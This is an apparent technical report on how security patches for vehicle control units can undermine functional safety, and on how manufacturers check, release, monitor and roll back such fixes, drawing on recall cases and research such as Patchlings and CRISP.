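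The sender also has to calculate the code, and the receiver has to check it. Many control units leave this work to a hardware security module, an isolated part of the chip that stores keys and performs cryptography. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) states that such a module must respond within a predictable, limited time. A low average response time is not enough for a brake command. If each check takes 0.1 ms and five other requests are already waiting, the command waits 0.5 ms before its own check begins.

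*Systematic Pattern Approach for Safety and Security Co-engineering in the Automotive Domain* (Amorim, Martin and colleagues, 2017) warns that a security measure may slow communication enough to make a command arrive late. Its example is the battery of a hybrid car, which can explode if overcharged. The paper rates a wrong estimate of the charge as ASIL C, and the safe state is to disconnect the battery and alert the driver. The design adds a monitoring channel that detects faults in the battery controller and triggers the safe state. If a later security fix delayed this trigger, the battery would charge for longer after a fault, even though the monitor and the security check both worked correctly.

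### Genuine messages rejected

Authentication can also block a genuine message altogether. Receivers often check a counter so that an attacker cannot record a message and resend it later. If the sender restarts and its counter falls behind, the receiver rejects new messages as old until the two units synchronise again. A workshop can cause a similar problem by fitting a replacement control unit without the right key.

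Losing one message may be harmless if another follows within milliseconds. If errors are independent and the receiver rejects 1 in 1,000 messages, it would reject three in a row in about one in a billion sequences of three. But a counter mismatch makes the receiver reject every message until the mismatch is corrected, so a low average error rate gives little assurance against consecutive rejections.

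Stricter filters can reject valid data in unusual situations, which are often the ones in which safety functions matter. Suppose a patch blocks some forged messages by discarding wheel speeds that change faster than a car can physically slow down. On ice, a braked wheel can lock and drop from 80 km/h to zero while the car keeps moving, so the filter would discard the reading that the anti-lock brakes need.

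Warnings from other vehicles involve the same trade-off, with less time to decide. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) points out that dropping a suspicious message may mean dropping a real emergency alert. Vehicles send safety messages every 100 ms, and the paper's proposed on-board system has 10 ms to accept, drop, quarantine or escalate each one. Roadside computers then have 50 ms to compare observations from several vehicles and resolve conflicts between safety and security.

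The harm from wrongly rejecting a message depends on the kind of message. If a car travelling at 108 km/h rejects a routine position message, it travels only 3 metres in the 100 ms before the next one. If it rejects a warning about a collision ahead, a second warning may not arrive in time.

### Memory and start-up time

A patch also needs memory, and small controllers often have little to spare. Designers set aside a fixed amount of working memory, called a stack, for each task. If the new code needs more than that amount, it may overwrite another task's data. Memory protection can prevent this, but the controller may then have to stop or restart the task.

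Liu and colleagues' hotpatching system increased software size by 6 to 7 percent and needed about 630 bytes of additional stack for up to 32 patches. These additions would fit easily on their test chip, which had 256 kilobytes of working memory and 2,048 kilobytes of program memory, but an older controller's memory may have been nearly full when it left the factory.

Medam and Bruce note that hardware security modules have little protected memory and a fixed number of key slots, while vehicles remain in use for 10 to 20 years. A fix that gives each network connection its own key may need more slots than the module has. Developers would then have to share keys between connections or redesign the fix.

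Many control units also use secure boot, which verifies the software's digital signature before it runs. This stops an attacker from installing modified code but lengthens every start. For example, a controller might take 120 ms to start and have a limit of 200 ms. If a patch makes it check another 2 megabytes at 20 megabytes per second, the start takes 220 ms.

A driver would hardly notice the extra 100 ms when getting into the car. But a control unit can also restart during a journey, for instance after its supply voltage drops. If the fault-tolerant time interval is 200 ms and the safety concept relies on a restart, the patched controller recovers too late.

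### Loss of separation between critical and non-critical software

Manufacturers once gave most functions their own control unit. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) describes a shift towards controllers for whole groups of functions or areas of the vehicle, and towards powerful central computers. This reduces wiring and makes updates easier, but it can put software for brakes and entertainment on the same computer. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (De Vincenzi, Pesé and colleagues, 2024) identifies this mixing of critical and less critical software as a main security challenge.

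ISO 26262 allows software parts with different ASILs to share a computer if the lower-rated ones cannot disturb the higher-rated ones. Otherwise, engineers have to develop all of them to the highest ASIL involved. Engineers can separate the parts with protected memory areas and reserved processor time. They can also use a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one computer and keeps them apart.

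A security fix may weaken this separation. For example, the fix may add an intrusion detection program, which needs wide access to look for malicious code and may have permission to stop other programs. If its developers wrote it to ordinary quality standards, without an ASIL, a bug in it could stop the brake software, which has ASIL D.

A security fix can also violate a safety requirement less obviously, through shared code. If the entertainment system and the brake controller's software use the same communication library, a correction for one changes the other as well. Liu and colleagues therefore let developers restrict a patch to particular tasks, while all other tasks keep running the original function. This leaves less to retest, but the other tasks remain vulnerable if an attacker can reach the flaw through them.

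Separate programs may also need the same security hardware at the same time. Medam and Bruce describe some designs that share cryptographic accelerators with the rest of the chip to save cost. If the entertainment system were decrypting a large download, a brake message might have to wait to be checked unless the hardware gave it priority.

### Security reactions that disable a needed function

When a security check fails, the cautious response is often to refuse access or stop the program. If an office computer won't start, its user loses some time, but shutting down a vehicle function may cause harm.

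The safe state depends on what remains after the shutdown. A driver without anti-lock control still has ordinary brakes, but in a car with purely electromechanical brakes, a shutdown after a failed signature check could leave the driver with no brakes. Losing power steering is safer in a car park than halfway through a bend. In a self-driving car, there may also be nobody ready to take over.

An attacker can also trigger the reaction on purpose, as with an oversensitive safety mechanism. If a patch makes a controller shut down its braking assistance after three messages with an invalid authentication code, an attacker can disable the function by sending three such messages. The patch does stop the attacker from forging commands, so whether it is an improvement depends on whether a forged command or the loss of braking assistance is worse for the people in and around the car.

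Kolb and colleagues mention intruders who trigger a fire alarm so that a safety lock opens. Similarly, if a car unlocks its doors after a crash, a thief might try to forge the crash signal. Requiring authentication for that signal would stop the thief, but if the crash destroyed the unit that holds the authentication key, the doors could stay locked.

Emergency shutdowns that a manufacturer orders from outside the vehicle raise the same question of what the driver has left.

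### Interrupted or mismatched installations

A control unit may become unsafe before the new code first runs. Most control units store their program in flash memory and run it directly from there. To replace old code, the unit has to erase a whole sector of this memory. During the erase, it cannot read the memory bank that contains the sector.

Liu and colleagues found that erasing memory took about 5.9 ms on an automotive test board. Their example brake task has a deadline of 0.5 ms, so an erasure at the wrong moment would block it for almost twelve times that long. Their prototype instead writes patches into empty memory, which blocked reading for less than 0.07 ms. The brake task met all its deadlines while the researchers installed a patch for a less urgent task. They did not test the prototype in a car.

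If power fails during a conventional installation, the control unit may be left without a complete program, old or new, and may not start again. The prototype writes the new code first and the entry that activates it afterwards, so an interrupted installation cannot activate an incomplete patch. It repairs any damaged memory at the next start, which takes 20 to 25 ms. Another approach keeps two full copies of the software and switches to the new one only after verifying it, but this doubles the program memory required.

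Withdrawing a patch can be difficult too. In the prototype, developers can replace a faulty patch with an empty one, but this does not restore data the faulty patch has already changed. Liu and colleagues leave a complete solution to future work.

A successful installation in one control unit can also cause a failure in another, because authentication needs compatible software in both the sender and the receiver. If the receiver starts requiring authentication codes before the sender can produce them, it rejects all of the sender's messages. Five control units with three possible software versions each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a manufacturer may have tested only the few it intended to release.

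### Fixes to learned perception

Carefully designed stickers on a stop sign may cause a camera system that uses a neural network to misread it. Developers can retrain the network with manipulated pictures, but this changes the weights, the internal numbers that the network also uses to recognise ordinary signs. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that such fine-tuning changes the system's behaviour and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete.

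A small loss of accuracy on ordinary signs could outweigh the benefit of the fix. If 100,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, one additional miss per 10,000 signs would mean 100 more missed signs every day. Manipulated signs may be far rarer. The survey discusses fine-tuning in general and does not measure this loss for a security fix, so these numbers only illustrate the comparison developers would have to make.

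### Updates that disabled drive or brakes

Liu and colleagues cite an industry count in which software-related problems accounted for 46 percent of US recalls in 2024, up from 14.2 percent in 2023, and affected 13.4 million vehicles. The count does not separate defects introduced by an update from those in the vehicle from the beginning.

Two recalls from 2025 clearly began with updates. In one, owners of Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids installed an over-the-air update on 10 October, and some then reported dashboard error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*, an article on Cars.com. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) gives the cause as incomplete communication between the telematics module, which connects the car to the outside world, and the processor that controls the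 hybrid drive. The drive processor could reset without warning.

By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. Two days later the manufacturer, FCA US, decided that 24,238 vehicles had a safety defect, though it knew of no accidents or injuries. It had already prevented further power losses with a change on its servers, but FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers on 23 October to stop selling the affected vehicles while the company developed a permanent remedy.

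Cars.com describes the Jeep update as an update for Uconnect, the car's entertainment and connectivity system. The recall documents do not identify it as a security fix. It may have contained security corrections, as many such updates do, but no evidence shows that they caused the failure. The case does show how a change to a communication module can cut a vehicle's propulsion.

Volvo's case concerned the brakes themselves. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) traces the fault to version 3.5.14 of the brake control software, which Volvo released on 25 April. If a driver coasted downhill for at least 100 seconds in a mode with strong regenerative braking, without touching the brake pedal, pressing the pedal could then produce no braking. NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) shortens the time to 90 seconds, attributes the problem to a faulty software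 modification, and lists three accidents without injuries.

Volvo received the first report of the symptom on 13 May but could not reproduce it until 11 June, 47 days after the release. It warned customers the next day and launched a recall on 16 June. The number of recalled vehicles fell from 14,014 in the original report to 11,469 in the amended one. According to Volvo Cars' *Recall R10329* (2025), cars from model years 2020 to 2024 were included only if a workshop had replaced their brake module. Two cars of the same model and year could therefore have different brake software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) shows that Volvo had repaired 11,328 vehicles, or 98.8 percent, by January 2026.

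The Volvo documents do not identify version 3.5.14 as a security fix either, so neither case is a documented example of a security patch that broke a safety function.

This is only weak evidence that security patches are harmless. US recall reports have fields for the defect, its cause and its remedy, but not for the purpose of the update that introduced it. Manufacturers may also avoid publicising security corrections, as the EC80 recall showed. Conflicts that engineers find before release do not lead to recalls.

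Estimating how often security fixes cause safety failures would also require knowing how many fixes there were. Even if 300 fixes in a row had caused no safety failure, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

The two recalls are stronger evidence that a manufacturer's pre-release checks can miss a dangerous side effect. The Volvo fault appeared only after a minute and a half of coasting in a particular mode, and the Jeep fault involved two modules with very different tasks. A security patch to the same software could fail in the same ways.

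## Checking that a security fix is safe before release

Before releasing a security fix, a manufacturer must check whether it disturbs anything that keeps the vehicle safe. Retesting the whole vehicle would be the most thorough check, but Liu and colleagues note that revalidation often takes months, and the vulnerability stays open in the meantime. Engineers therefore try to identify what the fix affects and check only that. They can overlook a dangerous side effect at any step, from describing the change to monitoring updated vehicles.

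### Describing the change

Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of update in *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates*. A corrective update fixes a bug so that the software meets its existing requirements. An adaptive update keeps software usable after something around it changes, such as the hardware or the law. A perfective update adds functions, and therefore requirements.

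For each component, they record changes to its interfaces, its contract (what it needs from its surroundings and what it promises in return) and its code. Two security fixes for a brake controller could look like this:

| | Length check on incoming messages | Authentication of incoming messages |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Unchanged | Each message carries an additional code |
| Contract | Unchanged, if the check is fast enough | Senders need the right key, and processing takes longer |
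| Code | Changed | Changed |

The length check is a corrective update. Adding authentication may also address a vulnerability, but it creates a new requirement for every sender. Guissouma and colleagues let a team skip the design step and the virtual integration step, in which engineers check models of the components together, if the update does not affect those steps. A team that classifies authentication as an ordinary bug fix might therefore skip the steps that would reveal its effect on the senders.

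### Tracing what the change affects

Engineers next look for the requirements, components and evidence that depend on the changed part. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) cites a study suggesting that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on such analysis. They seem to find the affected code more easily than the affected requirements, specifications and test cases.

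Kokaly and colleagues automate part of the search. Their algorithm needs models of the system before and after the change, and links from the parts of the system to the claims in its safety case. It gives every claim and piece of evidence one of three marks:

- **Revise:** its content refers to something that has changed.
- **Recheck:** its wording still fits, but it may no longer be true.
- **Reuse:** the change does not affect it.

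The example is a power sliding door that must not open above 15 km/h. One control unit reads the driver's switch, checks the speed and powers the door's motor. A redundant switch cuts the power line above 15 km/h, whatever the control unit does. If designers remove the redundant switch, the algorithm marks the four claims that mention it for revision. It also marks a claim about the control unit for rechecking, because the design diagram connects the unit to the switch.

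The algorithm flags some elements unnecessarily by design, but Kokaly and colleagues have shown that it misses no affected element. They propose six ways to reduce the false alarms, one of which is to link individual words instead of whole claims. For example, if a claim says that a control unit sends accurate speed information to the redundant switch, an engineer would then have to revise only the reference to the switch.

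The guarantee can cover only dependencies that the models contain. Suppose a security fix makes the door's control unit reject speed messages without a valid code. The algorithm would flag claims about that unit and the parts connected to it. But if the unit also runs an unrelated task on the same processor, and the models omit this, the algorithm would not flag the claim that that task meets its deadline. To catch the timing conflict between a communication task and a brake task, engineers have to model shared processors, memory and networks as well as the flow of messages.

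*Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that researchers at McMaster University in Canada are developing with General Motors to record such links during development. Safety experts first model the required activities, their outputs and the conditions that the outputs must meet. Engineers fill in the model as they carry out the activities, so a later change can be traced to the reviews and test results that used the old design. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (2024) demonstrates how these links can be used to analyse the effects of a change on safety.

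### Why variants multiply the work

A fix that is safe in one car may be unsafe in another with different equipment or software. *Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems* (Chechik, 2025) points out that *n* optional features can produce up to 2ⁿ products. Its example is a driver assistance system with five features, which would allow 32 combinations if all were optional. Only 10 are valid, because hardware monitoring is mandatory and lane centring requires both lane detection and an alarm system.

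Over-the-air updates multiply the number of valid combinations, because some owners skip updates and some cars rarely have a good connection. If owners can install or skip three updates independently, the 10 combinations become 10 × 2³ = 80. Annable and colleagues treat every update as creating a new variant, whose hardware must meet the new software's assumptions.

Guissouma and colleagues reduce the work of checking a fix with a "150% model", which contains every component that any variant of the vehicle could have. Engineers select the part of the model that the fix affects and check the relevant variants within that part. Before a download, the car sends its exact configuration to the manufacturer's server, which offers only software that engineers have found compatible with that configuration.

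Chechik's approach analyses all variants together, which avoids repeating the analysis for every product. Engineers attach a condition to each part of a model, such as "only with lane detection", and an adapted analysis tool reports which combinations of features would violate a requirement. The analysis does not cover variants missing from the model, such as a car that a workshop has fitted with a brake module running different software.

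### Contracts between components

A contract consists of assumptions about a component's surroundings and the guarantees about its behaviour as long as those assumptions hold. Engineers can check a new component against the contract instead of analysing the whole vehicle again.

In the timing example, the brake task needs 3 ms of processor time and has a deadline of 6 ms, while a more urgent communication task runs every 5 ms. The brake task's contract could be:

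- **Assumption:** the communication task takes at most 2 ms each time it runs.
- **Guarantee:** the brake command is ready within 6 ms.

A security fix that lengthens the communication task from 1 ms to 1.8 ms satisfies the assumption, so the brake task doesn't need to be analysed again. Lengthening the communication task to 2.5 ms would violate the assumption, and the check would fail before anyone installed the software.

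To combine two components with assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂, Guissouma and colleagues use these rules:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Each letter stands for a set of permitted behaviours. The combination provides both components' guarantees. Its surroundings have to meet both components' assumptions, except those that the components' own guarantees already ensure. For example, if the communication task guarantees that it takes no more than 2 ms, the rest of the vehicle does not have to ensure that limit.

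A new version can safely replace an old one if it works in every environment the old version's contract allowed and still meets every guarantee in that contract. A brake controller that newly requires authenticated messages fails this test because it requires more of senders than the old version did. The check therefore catches installations where the receiver has the new software but the sender does not.

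In *Safety Analysis of Over-the-air Updates for CPS* (January 2026), Bisceglia, Zanenga and colleagues proved that an update preserves the system's safety properties if it satisfies its contract. They also extended a tool that checks contracts written as tables of conditions in Simulink, a program widely used to design control software. They tested the tool on 20 updates they defined for ten control problems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. It found problems in nine of the updates and confirmed that all were safe after corrections. Each analysis took less than a minute.

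This speed would suit an urgent fix, but the team wrote the updates itself, and the problems did not come from cars. The proof also covers only the properties that engineers wrote down. A contract that only requires the communication task to reject forged messages and accept genuine ones sets no limit on delay, so the 2.5 ms fix would pass. Nitsche, Rakow and colleagues (2025) state more generally in *Contract Based Design for Software Defined Vehicles* that functional correctness alone cannot guarantee safety.

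*Using Multi-Viewpoint Contracts for Negotiation of Embedded Software Updates* (2016) proposes checking an update's function, timing and security, each with a method suited to it. The manufacturer would run some of the checks in the laboratory, and the vehicle, which has limited computing power, would run the rest after delivery. This would catch more conflicts than a purely functional contract, but a false assumption could still let an unsafe update through. For example, if every contract assumes that wheel speeds cannot change faster than a car can slow down, a filter that discards the sudden drop in speed when a wheel locks on ice will pass all the checks.

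### Ranking and selecting tests

Tests can reveal effects that nobody wrote into a contract, but there may be too many to run after every fix. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) presents CRISP, a method that uses results from before an update to decide which tests to run first and which to skip.

CRISP gives each test a fitness value, which is the smallest margin by which the car met a requirement during the test. Suppose a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the one ahead. If the gap shrinks to 25 metres in one test and to 50 in another, the values are 5 and 30. A negative value means that the car violated the requirement. After an update, engineers run the tests in order of their old values, lowest first, on the theory that a car that barely passed before is the most likely to fail now.

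To leave tests out, CRISP compares different vehicles in the same driving scenario *s*:

Δ(s) = highest fitness value − lowest fitness value

If Δ(s) exceeds a threshold θ chosen by the engineers, they run the tests for all the vehicles. Otherwise, they run only the test with the lowest value and use its result for the others. On a simulated stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, the values of seven vehicles differed by only 0.94. With a threshold of 5, CRISP would test only the pickup truck, which had come closest to violating the requirement.

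The trial used a Simulink model of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, seven vehicles from city car to sports car, and 22 scenarios, 12 of them copied from real roads. Each vehicle had to stay at least 20 metres from the car ahead and within one metre of the lane's centre. All 224 tests passed with the original software. The researchers then made five changes to the software, and each caused some tests to fail.

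They compared CRISP with random order and with AP-DISC, an existing method that starts with the tests in which a signal changes abruptly. The first three columns of numbers in this table show how many tests each method ran until it found a failure, including the failing test. The figures for random order are averages of five attempts. The last column shows the failures CRISP found when it ran only one vehicle per scenario.

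| Change | CRISP | AP-DISC | Random | Failures found with one vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control uses only 10% of its braking force | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 39 of 46 |
| Following distance falls from 20 to 10 metres, with weaker braking | 9 | 3 | 2.8 | 22 of 23 |
| Lane keeping uses only 10% of its steering capability | 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 27 of 33 |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 8 of 25 |
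| Lane keeping receives only 10% of the road's curvature signal | 1 | 1 | 13.2 | 7 of 7 |

Overall, CRISP found failures earlier than the other methods, averaging 0.74 on a scale where higher scores mean earlier detection, compared with 0.69 for AP-DISC and 0.49 for random order. Its advantage in the statistical comparison was small, with an effect size of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. But AP-DISC found the first failure sooner, after 1.6 tests on average compared with 3.0 for CRISP, which may matter more to a manufacturer that will stop the release at the first failure.

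Running one vehicle per scenario saved 26 percent of the simulation time for cruise control and 30 percent for lane keeping. These percentages are more reliable than the paper's hours, which do not add up: it gives 59 hours for the full set of tests but only about 15 and 9.5 hours for its two parts. At low thresholds, CRISP saved time on the cruise control tests without missing any failures. Its worst result was for the change to lane keeping's planning, where it missed 17 of 25 failures. The count also favors CRISP, because it treats an omitted test as a detected failure if the test that represents it fails.

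Bombarda and colleagues conclude that CRISP works best for small updates and for vehicles that behave alike. All five of their changes altered the control software directly, and none was a security fix. CRISP might catch a filter that discards valid wheel speeds if the tests included an icy road and the filter was part of the model. It would miss a cryptographic check that delays the brake task on a real control unit, unless engineers had added the delay to the simulation. To catch such conflicts, the manufacturer also needs to measure timing on the actual hardware.

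### Assurance cases for updates

An assurance case combines the results of these checks into an argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, secure or both. A safety case is one kind. The main claim branches into narrower claims, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report.

Chowdhury, Lesiuta and colleagues, in *Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates*, developed a template for such cases at McMaster with researchers from Toyota. They based it on ISO 26262 and SAE J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook that preceded ISO/SAE 21434. The template has six main branches:

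- The requirements are correct.
- The implementation meets them.
- The vehicle remains safe when someone maintains it.
- People operate it within its assumptions.
- The manufacturer controls its configurations.
- The manufacturer controls changes.

The template also specifies in advance what evidence each branch needs and what makes that evidence acceptable. This reduces the temptation to accept whatever evidence is available after development.

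To try the template, Chowdhury and colleagues examined a sample implementation of Uptane, an open-source system for securing vehicle updates. The relevant argument runs as follows:

1. The vehicle remains safe and secure during maintenance, including over-the-air updates.
2. This requires protection against an attacker who intercepts the communication between the vehicle and the manufacturer.
3. Evidence of protection is acceptable only if the vehicle encrypts the communication or signs it cryptographically.

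The sample implementation failed the third step when it requested the current time from the manufacturer's server. Each control unit adds a random number to the request and accepts the reply only if it contains that number. A main control unit sends all the numbers together, but in the sample implementation it did not sign or encrypt them.

An attacker could remove all the numbers from one request and then insert only some of them into the next. The main unit would accept the server's reply, but only the chosen control units would update their clocks. If a manufacturer had programmed every unit to require a recent time before installing software, some units would install an update and others would not. The vehicle could then run a combination of versions that nobody had tested. Signing the list of numbers would prevent this attack.

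The template exposed a security flaw that could affect safety. But the trial covered only one implementation, and the criterion that exposed the flaw came from a threat analysis, which might have been enough to find it without the rest of the argument. The template has separate safety and security branches under maintenance, so a fix could satisfy the criterion that all communication is signed even if checking the signature delayed a brake command. Chowdhury and colleagues recognise that separately derived requirements may conflict, and recommend integrating the hazard and threat analyses.

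Assurance 2.0, the newer approach that Chen and colleagues use for self-driving vehicles, adds "defeaters", which are explicit objections to a claim. For the brake controller, a defeater could be that the signature check may make the brake task miss its deadline. Engineers must then refute the objection with evidence or openly accept the remaining risk. This catches a conflict if someone thinks of it. Chen and colleagues also warn that teams sometimes write safety arguments to document decisions they have already made, and that maintaining the arguments by hand takes a lot of time.

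Later work from McMaster and the University of Toronto tries to reduce that effort. Chechik works through the claim that the driver immediately regains full control whenever a driver assistance system raises an alarm. For this argument, Chechik assumes that the driver is present, conscious and able-bodied, and makes a separate claim for each alarm. A mathematical check of the control software supports each claim, along with an expert's confirmation that the formula checked expresses the requirement correctly.

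To cover a range of vehicles, Chechik attaches a condition to each of these claims. For example, the claim about unrecognised lane markings applies only to cars with lane detection. A manufacturer that fixes the lane detection software could use the conditions to find the cars whose arguments need rechecking. If the fix instead changed how quickly the driver receives an alarm, the argument would help only if it defined "immediately" as a limit in milliseconds.

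In Annable and colleagues' framework, claims refer to the detailed evidence instead of repeating it, for example by stating that every planned test passed. This lets engineers replace old test results without rewriting the argument. When they presented the framework in May 2024, Annable and colleagues were still working on support for product families and on generating parts of the arguments automatically.

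### Limiting the effects of a fix with Patchlings

Patchlings, the hotpatching system from the University of California, Irvine, and Bosch, takes a different approach. Instead of predicting everything that a fix might affect, Liu and colleagues try to limit its effects so that engineers have less to check. Developers prepare the original software with placeholders at the start of its functions. When a task calls one of these functions, the following happens:

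1. The placeholder checks whether the task has any patches. A single 32-bit number records this for up to 32 tasks.
2. If it does, a dispatcher looks for a patch for this function and checks whether the patch names the current task.
3. The patch runs either before the original function or instead of it.
4. The dispatcher deducts the patch's worst-case execution time from a buffer of time reserved for the task.
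5. At the end of its cycle, the task idles for whatever remains in the buffer.

A patch that fits into the buffer thus runs only in the tasks it names and does not lengthen their cycles.

The tests used an NXP S32K148EVB board with a single-core processor of a kind common in vehicle control units. With a patch installed for the task, a placeholder and the dispatcher added about 3.9 microseconds per call on FreeRTOS and 3.3 on Zephyr. With no patch installed, the placeholder still added 2.1 microseconds on FreeRTOS and 1.5 on Zephyr. The software grew by 6 to 7 percent, or about 8 kilobytes on FreeRTOS and 62 on Zephyr.

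Liu and colleagues based their patches for the seven published vulnerabilities on the official fixes. The times below, in microseconds, compare each patch with an ordinary fix:

| Vulnerability | System | Type | Ordinary fix | Patchlings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-32020 | FreeRTOS | Missing bounds check | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| CVE-2021-31571 | FreeRTOS | Integer overflow | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| CVE-2021-31572 | FreeRTOS | Integer overflow | 13.9 | 17.4 |
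| CVE-2020-10023 | Zephyr | Buffer overflow | 12.6 | 16.7 |
| CVE-2020-10024 | Zephyr | Privilege escalation | 200.6 | 207.6 |
| CVE-2020-10067 | Zephyr | Integer overflow | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| CVE-2023-3725 | Zephyr | Stack overflow | 3.7 | 7.3 |

The patches were between 16 and 172 bytes long. The fix for CVE-2020-10024 changed low-level assembly code, for which Patchlings has only preliminary support. Liu and colleagues warn that such patches can easily introduce hidden effects that are hard to verify.

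The most ambitious claim made for Patchlings is that it removes the need for time-consuming validation of the whole system after each patch. For timing, this holds only if the worst-case execution times of the tasks and patches are correct and the buffers do not run out.

Suppose a task has a buffer of 40 microseconds and a patch has a recorded worst-case time of 6 microseconds. If the task calls the patched function six times in a cycle, the patch uses 36 microseconds and the task idles for the remaining 4. A seventh call brings the total to 42, which exceeds the buffer. In the published outline, the dispatcher runs the patch without first checking that enough time remains, so developers have to know the maximum number of calls in advance.

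An incorrect worst-case time is harder to notice. If the patch takes 9 microseconds but is recorded as taking 6, one call leaves the task idling for 34 microseconds instead of the correct 31. The task then exceeds its reserved time by 3 microseconds, although the buffer appears almost full.

Even with correct times and sufficient buffers, the system limits only some side effects. If the patched communication task rejects a genuine message, the brake task receives no command, even though the patch never runs in the brake task. A patch can also delay a signal that its task sends halfway through a cycle, because the idle time that compensates for the patch comes at the end of the cycle. If the patch introduces message authentication, other control units need changes too.

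In their braking test, Liu and colleagues patched only a less urgent task. The result supports the claim that installing and running a small patch need not disturb a more urgent task on the same control unit, but it does not settle these cases. If a patch only adds a short bounds check to a task that calls the function a known number of times, engineers might reasonably limit their timing checks to that task. They would still have to trace where the task's outputs go.

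Liu and colleagues designed Patchlings to follow the main rules for ASIL D software, such as using only memory reserved in advance. They call it "compliance-ready" but do not claim certification. They leave that to manufacturers and suppliers because it covers the whole system, including sensors and mechanical parts. Patchlings cannot help most vehicles already on the road, because the placeholders and buffers have to be in the software before the vulnerability appears.

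### Involving the approval authority

Once the checks are complete, the manufacturer decides whether the fix affects a type approval. According to Guissouma and colleagues, UN Regulation 156 requires a new approval whenever an update influences a safety criterion of the system. In practice, the manufacturer makes the first assessment, so the authority will not learn of an effect that the manufacturer's engineers overlooked.

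A length check that leaves the controller's braking behaviour unchanged may require only an internal record. If a fix changes how the brakes respond, the manufacturer has to involve the authority. A fix may also slow fault detection without affecting any approved value, so the manufacturer should have the impact analysis and timing measurements ready before the decision and should not assume that a fix is safe because it needs no new approval.

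### Releasing in stages

A manufacturer can send the fix to a small group of vehicles first and extend the release if no problems appear. A larger group is more likely to reveal a fault. If a new fault affects one car in 5,000 each week, the chance of seeing it at least once in the first week is about 18 percent with 1,000 cars and 98 percent with 20,000.

The group must also include the right vehicles. If 1 percent of the fleet has an unusual brake module, a random group of 100 cars has a 37 percent chance of including none with that module. Selecting cars from every known variant avoids this.

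Volvo received its first report of the 2025 brake fault 18 days after releasing the software, so a one-week trial would have ended too soon. However, every additional week of a trial leaves the rest of the fleet vulnerable, and an attacker who obtains the new software can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. A manufacturer may therefore have to shorten the stages of a security fix's release and do more testing beforehand.

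### Watching the result and rolling back

After a workshop update, a technician can check that the vehicle works. Annable and colleagues point out that the owner may not know how the vehicle should behave after an update, so its own software has to recognise a failure. Chowdhury and colleagues mention an over-the-air update to an entertainment system that made the head-up display restart repeatedly with bright purple flashes.

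Guissouma and colleagues send monitoring programs with the update. These compare the new software's behaviour with its contract and report any violation to the manufacturer. Such a program could have reported the Volvo fault without waiting for a complaint, as soon as a driver pressed the pedal and the car did not slow down. It would not have prevented that first failure, and it cannot detect a problem that the software's contract omits.

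If the violation is serious enough, the vehicle can return to the previous software or continue with reduced functions. Annable and colleagues want this rollback to be automatic, because a failed update could otherwise leave the owner stranded, possibly in a hazardous place. However, a rollback also brings back the vulnerability that the update fixed. If the flaw is in an entertainment system's internet connection, it may be safer to keep the new software and switch the connection off.

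Rollback also creates a security problem, because attackers may try to reinstall an old version to exploit its vulnerabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend version control to prevent this. If that protection rejects every older version, it blocks legitimate rollbacks too. The manufacturer can instead release the earlier code under a new version number and signature, after checking that it still works with the software now in the other control units.

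## Protecting vehicles until the fix is installed

A manufacturer may know about a dangerous vulnerability for months before every vehicle has the fix. Until then, it can limit the danger with an interim response, such as blocking a connection or switching off a feature. Many interim responses also remove something that protects people, so they need their own safety assessment.

### From discovery to an installed fix

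Developing, checking and, where necessary, approving a fix all take time, and the vehicles then have to receive it.

The measured durations cover only parts of this process. Tesla released its 2016 update ten days after the researchers' report. Volvo issued its recall 34 days after the first report of its 2025 brake fault, and took about seven more months to repair nearly all the cars. For conventional updates to control units, revalidation alone often takes months, according to Liu and colleagues.

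Over-the-air updates do not reach every computer in a vehicle. Grimm notes that Mercedes can remotely update more than 50 electronic components of its S-Class, but a modern vehicle can contain many more. Liu and colleagues explain that control units deep inside the vehicle are especially hard to update over the air, partly because changing one can affect the whole system.

Owners who postpone an update prolong the exposure. If 5 percent of a fleet of a million cars go without an available update for a year, those 50,000 cars accumulate 2.6 million car-weeks of exposure, as much as if the manufacturer had released the update to the whole fleet 2.6 weeks later.

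A manufacturer can fix a flaw in its own servers without updating any cars. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes how, in early 2026, two researchers broke into the servers of two carmakers and could unlock and start any of the companies' connected cars in several regions of the world. Both carmakers have since fixed the weaknesses, which included administrator credentials that ordinary users could see. Such flaws may be a growing share of the total. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities have shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it.

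### AI and the number of vulnerability reports

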